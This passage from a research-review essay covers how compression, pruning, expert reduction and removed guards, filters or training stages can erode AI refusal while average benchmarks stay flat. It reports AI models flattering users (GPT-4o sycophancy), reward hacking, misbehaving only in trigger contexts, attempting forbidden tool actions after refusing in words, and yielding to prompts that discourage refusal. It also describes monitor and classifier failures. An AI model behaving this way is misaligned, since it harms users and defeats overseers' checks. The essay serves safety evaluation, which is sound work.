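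Accuracy in 170 classes changed by significantly more or less than the average, whereas an even loss would have lowered each class by a little under a point. Each test had a 5% chance of a false positive, so chance alone would have produced only about 50 such classes. With 90% of the weights removed, overall accuracy was still 72.60%, but the number of significantly affected classes rose to 637. Some classes gained relative to the average, but the losses were much larger than the gains, so most of the damage was concentrated in a small group of classes.

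Hooker and colleagues also looked for individual images that the pruned classifiers usually classified differently from the unpruned ones. At 90% pruning, these made up 10.27% of the test set. Many were poor test items. When 85 people examined a sample, they judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20% of the affected images, compared with 9% of the others, and 59% of the affected images showed several objects. The unpruned classifiers had got only about 40% of the affected images right. Pruning therefore did little harm where it only removed agreement with doubtful labels.

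The paper concludes that quantization damages classes less unevenly than pruning does. That holds for its comparison of 8-bit quantization with 90% pruning. But one form of 8-bit quantization and 30% pruning left the same accuracy, 76.46%, and that quantization shifted 119 classes while the pruning shifted 68.

### Choosing what to keep by average error

Many recent language models are mixture-of-experts models, in which a layer has many smaller blocks of computation, called experts, in place of one large block. For each token, a small network called a router scores the experts and picks a few, and the layer adds up their outputs, giving more weight to those with higher scores. Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B has eight experts in each layer and uses two per token. All eight take up memory, so a developer may want to delete some.

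One established method tests every combination of experts it could keep and picks the one that changes the layer's output least on general web text. This closely resembles removing components by their average contribution. Hu, Zhao and colleagues argue in *Mosaic Pruning* (2025) that the method keeps generalists, which help a little with everything, and discards specialists, which matter a lot on text that is rare in the sample. Their alternative keeps some generalists, groups the other experts by the kinds of text each handles well, and keeps one expert from every group.

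They pruned Mixtral both ways and tested it on seven general benchmarks and on specialised ones, including GSM8K for mathematics and HumanEval for programming. All scores are percentages.

| Experts kept per layer | Method | General average | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 8 | Average error | 72.7 | 28.7 | 82.3 |
| 6 of 8 | Mosaic Pruning | 74.0 | 51.3 | 83.5 |
| 4 of 8 | Average error | 62.4 | 22.4 | 1.2 |
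| 4 of 8 | Mosaic Pruning | 69.0 | 28.4 | 71.3 |

With six experts left, the two versions differ by 1.3 points on the general average and by 22.6 on mathematics. A developer who looked only at the general average would think the choice of method hardly mattered. With four experts left, the version chosen by average error solved 2 of HumanEval's 164 problems, while the other solved 117. In that case the developer would have had some warning from the general average, which had fallen 13 points from the unpruned model's 75.5.

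On a harder mathematics test, however, the two methods scored within a point of each other, and with four experts the older method was slightly ahead. Hu and colleagues don't give the unpruned model's scores on the specialised tests, so the size of the total loss is unknown. Their method also used more varied sample text, which may account for part of the gap on GSM8K. Mixtral lost skill at mathematics and programming, not protection against harm.

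### Running fewer experts

A developer can also keep all the experts in memory but run fewer of them for each token, which saves time and requires changing one number in the settings. *You Only Need 2/3 of the Chosen Experts* (Chen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reports that keeping about two thirds of the experts the router selects preserved 98.8% of performance on average across nine models. Its eleven main benchmarks cover knowledge, mathematics, programming and reasoning, but none measures refusal.

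Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (*SafeStart*, November 2026) tested that setting on nine mixture-of-experts models, using 472 harmful requests from two public collections. They presented each request plainly, then with added text that discouraged refusal, and then with text that dictated how the answer should begin. The original and reduced models answered the same prompts with random word choice turned off, so the comparison is paired. The model Llama Guard 3 classified each answer as safe or harmful. Harmful compliance is the share of requests that got a harmful answer.

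The table gives the results for the seven models in the main analysis. Compliance figures are the original model's, in percent, and changes are in percentage points.

| Model | Compliance, plain request | Change | Compliance, refusal discouraged | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 7.6 | 0.0 | 46.6 | +18.4 |
| OLMoE | 3.4 | −0.6 | 24.2 | +9.5 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 12.3 | +3.4 | 43.6 | +6.6 |
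| Ling-lite | 8.7 | +0.8 | 41.7 | +0.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.7 | −0.6 | 6.6 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1.3 | 0.0 | 10.0 | −4.2 |
| Moonlight | 37.3 | −4.9 | 86.9 | −5.3 |

When the prompt discouraged refusal, compliance rose significantly in three models. It fell in Qwen3 and Moonlight, although Moonlight still complied with more than 80% of the requests. The other two models got worse only when Potraghloo and colleagues removed more experts. Accuracy changed little at the same setting, with MMLU scores falling by at most 1.8 points and GSM8K scores by at most 3.5.

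The rise in harmful answers from Qwen1.5-MoE is far too large to be noise. Removing experts turned 101 of its answers from safe to harmful and, judging by the net change, about 14 from harmful to safe. When the researchers ran the unmodified model twice with the prompts in a different order, 9 answers changed in one direction and 11 in the other. By human labels, the rise was 13.6 points counting only clearly harmful answers and 17.0 points counting partially harmful ones too. The evidence for DeepSeek-V2-Lite is weaker, because the human labels show a rise of only 2.5 points in clearly harmful answers, which isn't significant. Nobody labelled OLMoE's answers by hand.

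A team that tested Qwen1.5-MoE only on plain harmful requests would have found no net change in refusal, because the damage appeared only in requests that also contained text discouraging refusal.

How models weight their experts partly explains which ones got worse. Some models scale up the weights of the remaining experts when others are removed, so that the total stays the same. In others, removing experts also shrinks the experts' combined contribution to the layer. All three models that got significantly worse at this setting are of the second type.

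Lost accuracy doesn't explain the result, because a 4-bit version of Qwen1.5-MoE lost more accuracy than the version with fewer experts, yet its harmful compliance fell by 8.5 points. A developer choosing between the two by accuracy would have picked the version with fewer experts, which was less safe.

Potraghloo and colleagues then tested where in the computation the harm arises by running fewer experts only while the model read the prompt and produced its first token. They used the full model for the rest of the answer. This alone reproduced 91% of the rise in compliance in Qwen1.5-MoE and 62% in OLMoE. A model that opens with a refusal usually goes on to refuse, so a small disturbance at the start can decide the whole answer. Accuracy on mathematics or general knowledge benchmarks doesn't depend on the opening in the same way.

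The proposed remedy, SafeStart, runs all the experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens of the answer, and fewer after that. With the same prompts, the change in harmful compliance shrank to −0.6 points for Qwen1.5-MoE, +0.6 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and +1.3 for OLMoE. Running fewer experts had made the models generate text 15 to 28% faster when the server handled eight requests at once. SafeStart kept at least 85% of the speed gain in batches of 8 and 32, but 60 to 65% in a simulation of live traffic on Qwen1.5-MoE.

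The researchers fixed all the settings and tried 889 new requests. Running fewer experts raised compliance by 21.4 points in Qwen1.5-MoE, 5.8 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 10.3 in OLMoE. SafeStart cut those rises to 0.6, 2.6 and 0.8 points, which removed only a little over half of the increase in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. SafeStart protects only the opening that the model itself writes. When the prompt dictated the opening words, Ling-lite's compliance rose by 12.5 points with SafeStart and 6.8 without it.

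Still, a developer could keep most of the saving and most of the protection. The experts contributed to refusal mainly in the first few tokens of an answer, while most of the saving came from the hundreds of tokens that followed. A developer who relied on an average over whole answers could not have seen this, and would have had to choose between keeping all the experts and dropping some of them for the whole answer.

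### Storing numbers less precisely

Quantization is more common than removing experts, especially for models that run on phones and laptops. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (June 2026), Kadadekar audited 51 combinations of model and number format, based on six models. Kadadekar counted a combination as a hidden danger if a measure of quality fell by no more than 2 points, or rose, while the refusal rate fell by at least 10 points. Nine combinations met this definition, and their refusal rates fell by 12 to 68 points.

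Seven of the nine hidden dangers came from the 11 combinations that used AWQ or GPTQ, two methods that use sample text to decide how to round the weights to 4 bits. The other two came from the 34 combinations that used another family of formats, common in software for running models at home. Both were at about 2 or 3 bits, and none of that family's 22 combinations at 4 bits or more qualified. The number of bits is therefore a poor guide to whether rounding damages refusal, since AWQ and GPTQ often damaged it at 4 bits and the other family did not.

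To identify hidden dangers, Kadadekar's audit measured quality by how coherent a model's text was and how similar it was to reference answers, not by task accuracy. In the worst case, a Llama model with one billion weights lost 68 points of refusal while its similarity score rose by 8.5. Compression is unlikely to have improved the model that much, so the rise is a reason to distrust the similarity measure as well as a warning about refusal. Two language models judged the answers and agreed on 90% of labels. Switching judges changed none of the nine cases, but no person checked the labels.

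A fall in one compressed copy could also be a chance result of any change to the weights. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested this in three small chat models, with the main analyses fixed in advance. Copies at 8 bits changed the verdict on 3 to 10% of prompts but left the overall rate about the same. *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* reported a similar pattern in bias tests, where up to 21% of responses flipped while the total stayed unchanged.

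At 4 bits, two of Kaya's three models changed significantly, in opposite directions. Qwen2.5-3B became more likely to continue a harmful answer that the researcher had begun for it. The increase was 6.2 points according to an automated judge and 19.4 points according to Kaya's own labels, though the second figure has a wide margin of error. Llama-3.2-3B's rate of compliance with prompts designed to get around refusals fell by 10.3 points. It also refused more harmless requests written in a similar style, so it had not become better at recognising harm.

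Kaya then made six copies of each model with random changes to the weights, as large as the rounding errors but in a different pattern. The average effect on harmful answers was close to zero, so the two shifts came from the particular rounding errors rather than from random changes in general. When Kaya applied only half of Llama's rounding error, the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before, but it already complied 5.8 points less often. Kaya could not tell from the number of bits or the loss in prediction which copies would change, so the only reliable check was to compare each copy with its original.

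Checking ordinary usefulness doesn't reliably reveal the damage either, because the result depends on the test. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) tested a compressed Qwen3 model with four billion weights on 300 items per benchmark. At 4 bits, the model's compliance with deceptive requests rose by 11 points. Its score for following clear instructions fell by only 1 point, but its success rate on requests from real users fell by 8.3 points. A team that used only the clear-instructions score to measure general ability would have missed the damage.

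#### Why an average measure can miss refusal

Language models also keep a cache of intermediate results for earlier tokens so that they don't have to recompute them. This cache takes up a lot of space in long conversations, so developers store it less precisely too, which leaves the weights unchanged. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) tested this on eleven models, with 3.8 to 72 billion weights each, using 1,894 prompts.

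The researchers compared refusals with perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B's perplexity was only 1.03 times its original value, but the model answered 15.2% of the harmful requests it had previously refused. By contrast, a Llama model with a 3-bit cache lost just 1.7% of its refusals although its perplexity rose sharply. Gemma-2's refusals held up at 3 bits, but it lost 91.8% of them at 2 bits. A Qwen model failed at 6 bits, but its perplexity was 1,803 times its original value, so a perplexity check would have caught the problem before release.

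The Mistral figure includes only refusals that turned into compliance. It doesn't subtract cases where compliance turned into refusal, and Kaya's 8-bit copies suggest that some flips will occur even without a net change.

Xu and colleagues explain the mismatch with an argument about averages. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with thousands of directions. Perplexity reflects how well the whole representation survives rounding, while refusal depends on a few directions. Let α be the signal in a typical refusal direction divided by the signal in an average direction. If rounding adds equal noise everywhere, then:

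signal-to-noise ratio for refusal = α × signal-to-noise ratio overall

If the signal is 100 times as strong as the noise overall and α is 1/100, the noise is as strong as the signal in the refusal directions. Refusal could then fail while the model's overall performance barely dropped. The benchmark mean hid component C's effect in a similar way. The argument explains what Xu and colleagues observed only if α is very small, between about 1/1,000 and 1/100. Models also seem to differ in where they carry the signal for refusal.

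#### Emergencies in a medical benchmark

All of these studies treat harmful requests as one group or a few. Twagirayezu and Mitra (2026), in *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks*, separated cases by how much was at stake. They compressed five models with seven or eight billion weights, some trained for medicine, to 8 and 4 bits. They tested three of the models on 150 conversations from HealthBench, 19 of which were emergencies.

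At 4 bits, the overall score of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.236 to 0.229, a relative loss of 3.0%. Its score on emergencies fell from 0.289 to 0.212, a loss of 26.8%. Emergencies made up 13% of the conversations, so this drop alone would have lowered the overall score by about 0.010. The overall score fell by only 0.007 because scores on the other conversations rose slightly.

The result is an apt illustration, but the evidence is weak. It comes from only 19 conversations, and each model graded its own answers, so compression may have altered the grading as well. Twagirayezu and Mitra call the result preliminary. Another model they tested, Llama-3.1-8B, showed the reverse pattern, losing 23.0% overall and only 2.6% on emergencies.

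Qwen2.5-7B refused 37.3% of 450 harmful medical requests before compression and 30.7% after, a net loss of about 30 refusals. Its accuracy on a medical exam fell by half a percentage point. When compressed to 8 bits, by contrast, the models changed little on most tests.

### From parts of a network to safety components

Unlike a filter, an expert or a weight was not built to prevent harm, and it does many jobs at once. Pruning can change everything the model writes, while removing a filter leaves the model's own answers unchanged.

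Researchers can't always find a part of a network that is responsible for refusing. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) studied models that handle both images and text. The rate of genuine refusals was 32.5% after removing 30 parts that had seemed critical for safety, and 32.6% after removing random parts. The researchers had already pruned half the model's weights, so little of its ability to refuse may have remained. Potraghloo and colleagues, however, cite several studies of mixture-of-experts models in which removing a few carefully chosen experts stopped the model from refusing and left accuracy largely intact.

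The comparison is closest for training stages, whose effects are also spread through the weights. Compression can unintentionally undo part of what such a stage achieved, and further training may not restore it. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) reports that deleting whole layers from small models cut their refusal of unsafe prompts from 66–97% to 29–51%. Retraining the models to recover their abilities could raise or lower refusal, depending on the model family and the training data, and versions that stopped refusing harmless requests often refused fewer unsafe ones too.

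None of these experiments covers the largest commercial models, so the results may not extend to them. Kadadekar's largest models have about seven billion weights and Kaya's have four billion. Potraghloo and colleagues tested models with up to 57 billion. Xu and colleagues found that a 72-billion-weight model still lost 98.4% of its refusals with a 2-bit cache, while a 24-billion-weight model from Mistral tolerated a 4-bit cache better than a smaller related model. The largest commercial models also run behind monitors and filters that might catch some of the new harmful answers.

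The failures are also common, and many are not severe. Qwen1.5-MoE already complied with nearly half of the requests when the prompt discouraged refusal, and the collections include requests for help with petty dishonesty. The accuracy benchmarks did not detect the change because they contained no harmful requests. A few hundred suitable requests were enough to reveal the problem, and Potraghloo and colleagues could generate and judge 1,416 responses within minutes on one graphics card. A test of that size would be far too small to detect a failure that occurs once in 100,000 requests.

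## Experiments that removed monitors, filters or training stages

A component built for safety has a stated purpose, so researchers know which cases to score when they remove it. For a weapons filter, they can count the weapons requests that get through. Some published experiments report one success rate for everything the system should have stopped, while others measure the targeted danger separately from general ability.

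### Guards around a research agent

Huang and colleagues switched on their research agent's four guards in turn. Out of 828 queries, the guard on requests added about 105 successes, the guard on plans 28, the guard on sources 14 and the guard on reports 30.

A later guard gets credit only for queries that the earlier ones missed. Suppose the guard on sources could also have stopped 80 of the 105 queries that the guard on requests stopped. If the order were reversed, those 80 would have counted for the guard on sources, and the guard on requests would have added only 25. Huang and colleagues tested only one order, which isn't enough to calculate Shapley values.

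Dividing each gain by the number of remaining failures gives a somewhat fairer comparison. The guard on requests corrected about 19% of the failures that reached it, the guard on plans 6%, the guard on sources 3% and the guard on reports 7%. The guard on reports did slightly better than the guard on plans, even though three other guards had already missed the failures that reached it.

The guard on sources still looks like the one to remove, but it may have added little because it was weak rather than because the other guards made it redundant. With o4-mini, the model used in this experiment, it detected malicious sources in only about 12% of cases. When Huang and colleagues ran the guards on GPT-5 and left the agent unchanged, the overall success rate rose from 53.73% to 62.53%. They don't say which guard improved most, but it may be worth trying a stronger source guard before removing it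 altogether.

The agent also wrongly refused fewer harmless queries overall when it had guards. The rate was 13.73% with no guards, 6.39% with the guard on requests and 6.51% with all four.

The ablation table reports only these two overall rates, not separate results for severe cases. The benchmark includes badly formatted tables and oversized requests as well as dangerous subjects, so the 14 successes from the guard on sources could be trivial or very important. Most of the guards assign severity grades, so a team could count the most severe cases separately with little extra work.

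### Scoring each layer against each type of harm

Sohail and Haider propose a more informative design in *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026). Their system sits between a language model and a company's customer records. The model proposes an action, such as changing a client's phone number, and three safety layers check it. A permission filter hides actions the user isn't allowed to take. Validation rejects incomplete requests and asks for clarification when a name is ambiguous. A confirmation gate holds sensitive actions until the user approves them. The company's own software then runs its usual checks before it changes any records.

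Sohail and Haider planned to switch off one layer at a time and record the change in every safety measure. The results would form a table with a row for each layer and a column for each type of harm. A layer with a small average contribution could still have one large entry, which would show the protection the company would lose by removing it.

They left this experiment for future work and instead switched off all three layers together, running 25 tasks with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The table below gives the combined score for each type of request, in percent. This score is the share of tasks completed multiplied by the share without an unsafe action.

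| Type of request | All layers on | Three layers off |
|---|---|---|
| Action the user may not take | 100 | 100 |
| Missing information | 100 | 100 |
| Ambiguous name | 75 | 0 |
| Several steps needing approval | 67 | 0 |
| Records in another workspace | 100 | 100 |
| Routine task | 100 | 83 |
| Action not yet published to the system | 100 | 100 |

Unsafe actions rose from none to 2 in 25 tasks (8%). Both happened among the four requests with ambiguous names, a rate of 50% for that group. In one of these requests, a user asked to update "John" when the company had three clients with that name. The user had permission to make the change and the request was well formed, so it passed the company's own checks.

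The permission filter, by contrast, made no difference to the outcome. Without it, the model attempted three forbidden actions, and the company's software blocked all of them. A company could remove the filter without letting those actions through, but only while its own authorisation checks work.

Sohail and Haider report that they confirmed one of their predictions, that disabling a layer increases only the failures it targets. Their experiment can't confirm this, because they never disabled a layer on its own. Either validation or the confirmation gate might have prevented the two errors.

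In one part of their plan, the team would test each layer mainly on the requests it was built for, such as the confirmation gate on multi-step tasks, which would leave most of the table empty. The gate can also help with ambiguous names, because a user who sees the wrong client's name there can cancel the action, but the team would discover this only by testing the gate on those requests too.

The samples are also very small. Each task ran once in each condition, and if losses and gains were equally likely, two changes would go in the same direction half the time. With every layer on, the system took no unsafe actions in 25 tasks, which is compatible with a true rate of about 11%. Sohail and Haider argue that some layers are ordinary code that gives the same result every time, so repeating the test would add nothing. That is reasonable for the permission filter, provided the code has no faults,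 but it doesn't apply to ambiguous names, where the outcome depends on the model. The full system asked for clarification in only three of four such cases.

Their combined score also gives little weight to severity. With the three layers off, the score would fall by 6.2 points if one more completed task became an unsafe action, and by 3.7 points if it became a harmless failure. An unsafe action therefore counts as 1.7 harmless failures, whether it adds a stray note to the wrong file or bills the wrong client.

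Removing the layers made each action about 1.5 seconds faster but reduced the number of completed tasks from 23 to 17, so a company would have made its product less useful by removing them. Without the validation layer, the model received only a general error message instead of being shown exactly which information was missing, and it had to guess.

*AgentBoundary* (2026) tests agents on 2,787 groups of related tasks and scores the completion of authorised work separately from the blocking of hidden harm. Adding a component that corrects the agent's reasoning raised completion in all ten setups but made blocking worse in two. In those two, a single average of both scores could have risen and hidden the loss of protection.

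### Filters on training data

General benchmarks show how much capability a model loses when its training data is filtered, but they usually don't measure the filter's benefit. *Deep Ignorance* measured both in models with 6.9 billion weights, trained from scratch with and without filtering. The strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, which removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents.

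The unfiltered model averaged 56.05% on four general tests, and the strictly filtered one averaged 55.53%. A third model, trained with a milder filter that used a classifier to restore some flagged documents in the last phase of training, averaged 57.88%. Nearly all of that gain came from one test, in which a model predicts the last word of a passage, so the gain is weak evidence that filtering improves general ability.

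On questions about biology relevant to biological threats, the unfiltered model averaged 39.66%, the strictly filtered model 29.90% and the model with a milder filter 30.38%. When the model couldn't compare the answer options side by side, strict filtering reduced its score from 36.34% to 24.44%, about what guessing would achieve. A developer who looked only at the general tests would expect removing the strict filter to add half a point. The biology test shows that removing it would also let the next model learn much of the knowledge the filter had kept out.

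The researchers had to exclude questions that other models could answer from the options alone before the biology test could show this clearly. On the original version, always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, and the researchers had trained their unfiltered model only until it scored about 50%. A filtered model could therefore have lost most of its knowledge and still scored nearly as well by choosing the longest answer. The questions they kept are harmless in themselves and test knowledge related to weapons, not the ability to make one.

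*Deep Ignorance* also tested filtering together with circuit breaking, a later training stage that disrupts a model's internal activations when it processes harmful text. On plain biology questions, either method alone reduced the model's knowledge about as much as both together. A developer who used both and then removed one would see little loss on a test made of plain questions.

Data filtering and circuit breaking protect against different attacks. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. When the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models could use it, while circuit breaking helped prevent this. Keeping both methods also helped against attackers who put worked examples in the prompt. No model withstood an attacker who both retrained it and supplied the passage.

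This experiment comes close to providing the evidence needed to decide whether to remove a component. It scored a severe danger separately, tested components alone and together, and repeated the test under attack. However, it measured the danger with multiple-choice questions and did not grade how harmful each answer would be.

The researchers also rewrote biology papers to contain false information and added them to the training data, hoping to make it harder for a model to learn the real facts later. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and the documents often increased the filtered models' scores on the biology test. Leaving the documents out is well supported, because the researchers measured their effect on the targeted knowledge and under attack.

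#### When filtering increases harmful behaviour

Filtering out dangerous facts doesn't necessarily teach a model to refuse harmful requests. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained small models (1.7 billion weights) on differently prepared text. One version used only text that a classifier rated completely safe. Others added harmful text rewritten to explain its context and risks, then conversations in which an assistant refuses harmful requests, and finally "moral education" articles about why certain behaviour is harmful.

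All the models then went through the same safety training. Attacks rarely succeeded against any of them afterward, so the choice of pretraining data seemed to make no difference. Maini and colleagues next gave each model a small amount of ordinary training on math word problems and repeated the attacks. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Pretraining text | General average | Attacks that succeeded after maths training |
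|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.8 | 38.8 |
| Only text rated safe | 42.7 | 43.8 |
| With rewritten harmful text added | 43.5 | 33.6 |
| With refusals also added | Not reported | 25.1 |
| With moral education also added | 42.9 | 20.0 |

The general averages differ by less than a point, while the attack success rates differ by nearly 24 points. A developer could have removed the rewritten text, the refusals and the moral education without noticing any loss on general tests or in an attack test run right after safety training. The loss would have appeared only after further training, which companies often do to adapt a model to their own work.

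Filtering alone made the models more vulnerable. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that never sees harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. *Deep Ignorance* suggests how to reconcile the two results. Precise scientific knowledge comes from few documents, so a filter can keep a model from learning it. A tendency to be rude or to comply with harmful requests doesn't depend on particular facts, so it can develop despite filtering. This is a hypothesis, but it is a good reason to test a data filter separately on each type of harm.

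In Maini and colleagues' figures, moral education brought the smallest gain of the three additions, at 5.1 points, compared with 10.2 for the rewritten text and 8.5 for the refusals. They write, however, that it brought the largest. Moral education was added last, and its measured gain might have been larger in a different order. The attack success rate doesn't distinguish severe requests from milder ones, so the table can't show which addition did most to prevent the worst answers.

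### Training stages that protect only in some contexts

A training stage can look very effective on ordinary questions but leave much of the problem in place elsewhere. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied models that had learned to write insecure code without warning the user. Training on this narrow task can make a model misbehave in unrelated ways, such as praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. The researchers then tried to repair the models by training them on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation.

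The repaired models could behave well on the usual test questions, such as how to make money quickly. But after all 10,000 examples, they could still misbehave when a prompt resembled the coding tasks. An ablation on the usual questions would therefore overstate the effect of the repair stage.

Mixing good examples with bad ones from the start had a similar effect. Dubiński and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary conversation. With up to 90% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers and 2.1% of GPT-4.1's answers to the usual questions were misaligned. When the researchers asked for answers as Python code, the rates were 22.3% and 31.2%, even when only 20% of the training data was insecure code.

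The trigger doesn't have to involve programming. Another version of GPT-4o was trained on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. It gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip. Its score on a general test of truthfulness matched the original model's.

A training stage that prevents most failures on the usual test questions can make other safety components look unnecessary. A monitor would have almost nothing to catch on those questions, though it might catch many failures in coding sessions. A team could then remove the monitor because the training stage seemed to have solved the problem.

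Dubiński and colleagues cite a similar result from MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, who studied reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit flaws in its training tasks. After later training on human ratings, the model was still misaligned, but only in certain contexts.

The difference between chatting and using tools matters especially because developers have tested safety mostly through chat. Yu (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, gave two models the same prompts and rules in 1,500 simulated financial scenarios. Both models followed the rules every time as chatbots, but broke them at rates of up to 85% when they had tools to carry out transactions.

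Suppose a benchmark has 950 chat items and 50 agent items. A model that passes every chat item and fails 85% of the agent items still scores 95.75%. A training stage that halved the agent failures would add only 2.1 points. If chat safety had started at 90%, a stage that raised it to 100% and did nothing for agents would add 9.5 points. A developer who had to drop one of the two stages would probably drop the one that protects agents, even if an agent can transfer real money by mistake.

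*Mind the GAP* (2026) reports 219 cases in which a model refused a request in words but still attempted the forbidden action with a tool, even though its instructions stressed safety. An evaluator who scored only the text would have counted these failures as successful refusals.

Counting only completed violations can also mislead. Yu found many more attempted violations than completed ones, because guardrails outside the model blocked some attempts. A low number of completed violations may therefore reflect the guardrails more than the model's training. Before removing a guardrail, a team needs to know how many violations the model attempts.

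### How long a measured contribution stays valid

A component's measured contribution applies to the versions of the model and components tested, and an update can change it. Evidence is mixed on whether protection survives further training. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) trained tool-using models for safety and then for helpfulness, and found that the safety training largely survived. But Maini and colleagues found that a little training on maths undid much of the protection in models pretrained on unfiltered text. Developers can't assume either outcome without repeating the test.

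Plaut also found that safer models were generally less helpful, and that training for both goals at once didn't avoid the trade-off. On a benchmark that measures only helpfulness, removing safety training would therefore tend to look like an improvement.

Updating a model creates an additional problem for classifiers that read its internal activations, because the update changes those activations. The lightweight first check in Cunningham and colleagues' weapons filter is one such classifier. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested how such a classifier might fail. They trained a simple one to recognise toxic comments from a language model's embeddings, then kept it fixed and altered the embeddings to imitate a model update.

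The classifier's AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. Its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and it made 72% of its errors with high confidence. A team that monitored average confidence, or looked only at low-confidence cases, could easily miss the failure.

It's unclear how often real updates cause this. Sahoo and colleagues simulated the change and acknowledge that they don't know how far embeddings move in practice. They also describe the damaging shift as about one degree, which doesn't match their main formula. The formula adds random noise of about 0.02 to each of 896 numbers. The total length of the noise is then:

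0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.6

The original embedding has a length of 1, so noise of this size turns it by about 31 degrees. Moving every embedding by 0.02 in the same direction would turn each one by about one degree. But that would change all the classifier's scores by nearly the same amount and leave their ranking almost intact. AUC depends only on the ranking, so the similar collapse that the paper reports for shifts of this kind is hard to explain. The study is better evidence that a classifier can fail while remaining confident than that small updates will make it fail.

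The study also compares a model without instruction training, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests, to one with it, and concludes that this training makes toxic comments harder to separate from harmless ones. But the first model had 0.6 billion weights and the second had 4 billion, so the difference could be due to size.

Even so, a component whose measured contribution is near zero may have silently failed rather than be unnecessary. If an update has broken a classifier, an ablation will correctly show that removing it barely reduces protection, but retraining it might restore its full value. A team can tell a broken component from an unnecessary one by running it on labelled cases that it caught before the update.

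Sahoo and colleagues recommend retraining such classifiers with every model update and testing them on newly labelled examples. A classifier that reads only the text doesn't depend on the model's activations, so it may need retraining less often. It can still become less accurate if the new model phrases harmful answers differently. An update may also change how much it has to block, as with ChatGPT's safeguard against erotic content.

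## Deployments in which the usual measures looked acceptable

In the experiments described so far, researchers removed something on purpose and knew roughly where to look for damage. A company that changes a live product relies mostly on its usual tests. Companies and accident investigators have published accounts of changes that passed such tests, or worked through long periods of ordinary use, and then caused trouble. None of these accounts shows that a company removed a safety component because its average contribution was small, so they are weaker evidence about that practice than an ablation. But they do show which measures people trusted and what those measures missed.

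### Flattery in GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company thinks this happened.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and data freshness. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI initially assessed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

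To illustrate the mechanism with invented scores, suppose the primary signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings count for 20% of the total, the frank answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. If they count for 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. Two changes that each moved 20% of the weight to signals like user ratings would look harmless when tested separately, but together they would favor the flattering answer, even though the primary signal stayed the same.

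OpenAI tested the combined model before release. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test (a comparison with the existing version) seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and no test in the release process tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the good user results, and later called this the wrong decision.

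A larger A/B test probably wouldn't have helped. People often prefer agreeable answers, so the test could count a failure as an improvement, and adding users would only have made the measurement of that preference more precise.

Anyone who used the new version could get these answers, and OpenAI doesn't say how many people they harmed. The company watched early usage and feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began fully restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

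OpenAI's changes weakened the protective signal in this case but didn't remove it, and they weren't prompted by an ablation showing that the signal had a small effect. An ablation using the same tests might well have shown a small effect, though, because none of the tests measured the behaviour that the signal was preventing.

### A workaround in Claude

Four months later, on 26 August 2025, Anthropic removed a workaround for a bug in the software that chooses Claude's words. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and this software then picks one of the more probable tokens. On TPUs, the Google chips that run some copies of Claude, it occasionally dropped the most probable token. Engineers added the workaround in December 2024 and removed it when they released new code that they believed fixed the cause. According to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*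 (2025), the workaround had also been masking a deeper fault.

That fault was in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. In some configurations, the method returned wrong results. Whether it failed could depend on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

An incident notice quoted by the software developer Willison (2025) lists a fault affecting some requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 between 26 August and 5 September. InfoQ (2025) reports that the fault affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Two unrelated bugs were degrading Claude's answers at about the same time, and one of them affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour. Users therefore reported a confusing mixture of symptoms.

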